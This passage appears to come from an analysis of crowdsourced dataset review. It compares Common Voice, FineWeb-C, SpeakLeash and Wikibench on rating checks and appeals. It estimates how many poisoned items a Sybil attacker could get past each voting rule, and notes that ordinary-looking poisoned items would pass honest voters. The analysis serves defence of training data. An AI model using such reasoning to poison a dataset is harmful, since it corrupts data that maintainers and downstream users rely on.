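| Common Voice | Votes on every clip, little visible checking of speakers | None in the 2022 forum posts | None documented |
| FineWeb-C | Mostly one rating a page, with rater IDs published | None documented | None documented |
| SpeakLeash survey | Seven or eight ratings a text, plus expert checks | None documented | None documented |
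| Wikibench | Several labels, with names and notes visible | Wikipedia's own | Discussion can change the label |

Wikibench does best because it runs inside Wikipedia and uses its existing institutions. The other projects check submissions far more than the people who make them. That was reasonable when the worst likely problem was a broken microphone and a speaker could re-record a good clip that was rejected. Appeals would matter more in a fine-tuning dataset, where a rejected example might have taken someone an hour to write.

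If a project doesn't check who its volunteers are, an attacker could vote through many fake (Sybil) accounts. Suppose one attacker controls a tenth of the votes and always approves bad items, while honest voters always reject them. If items are assigned at random, about 3% of the bad items would pass Common Voice's rule by getting two approvals before two rejections. SpeakLeash counts a text as harmful if at least 60% of raters say so, and with eight ratings per text, about 0.5% of the bad items would get through. If the attacker could choose which items to vote on, both rules would fail much more often, so random assignment is useful even in a project that trusts its volunteers.

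Those figures depend on honest voters recognising every bad item. If a poisoned item looked ordinary, honest voters would approve it themselves, and the attacker wouldn't need any extra accounts.
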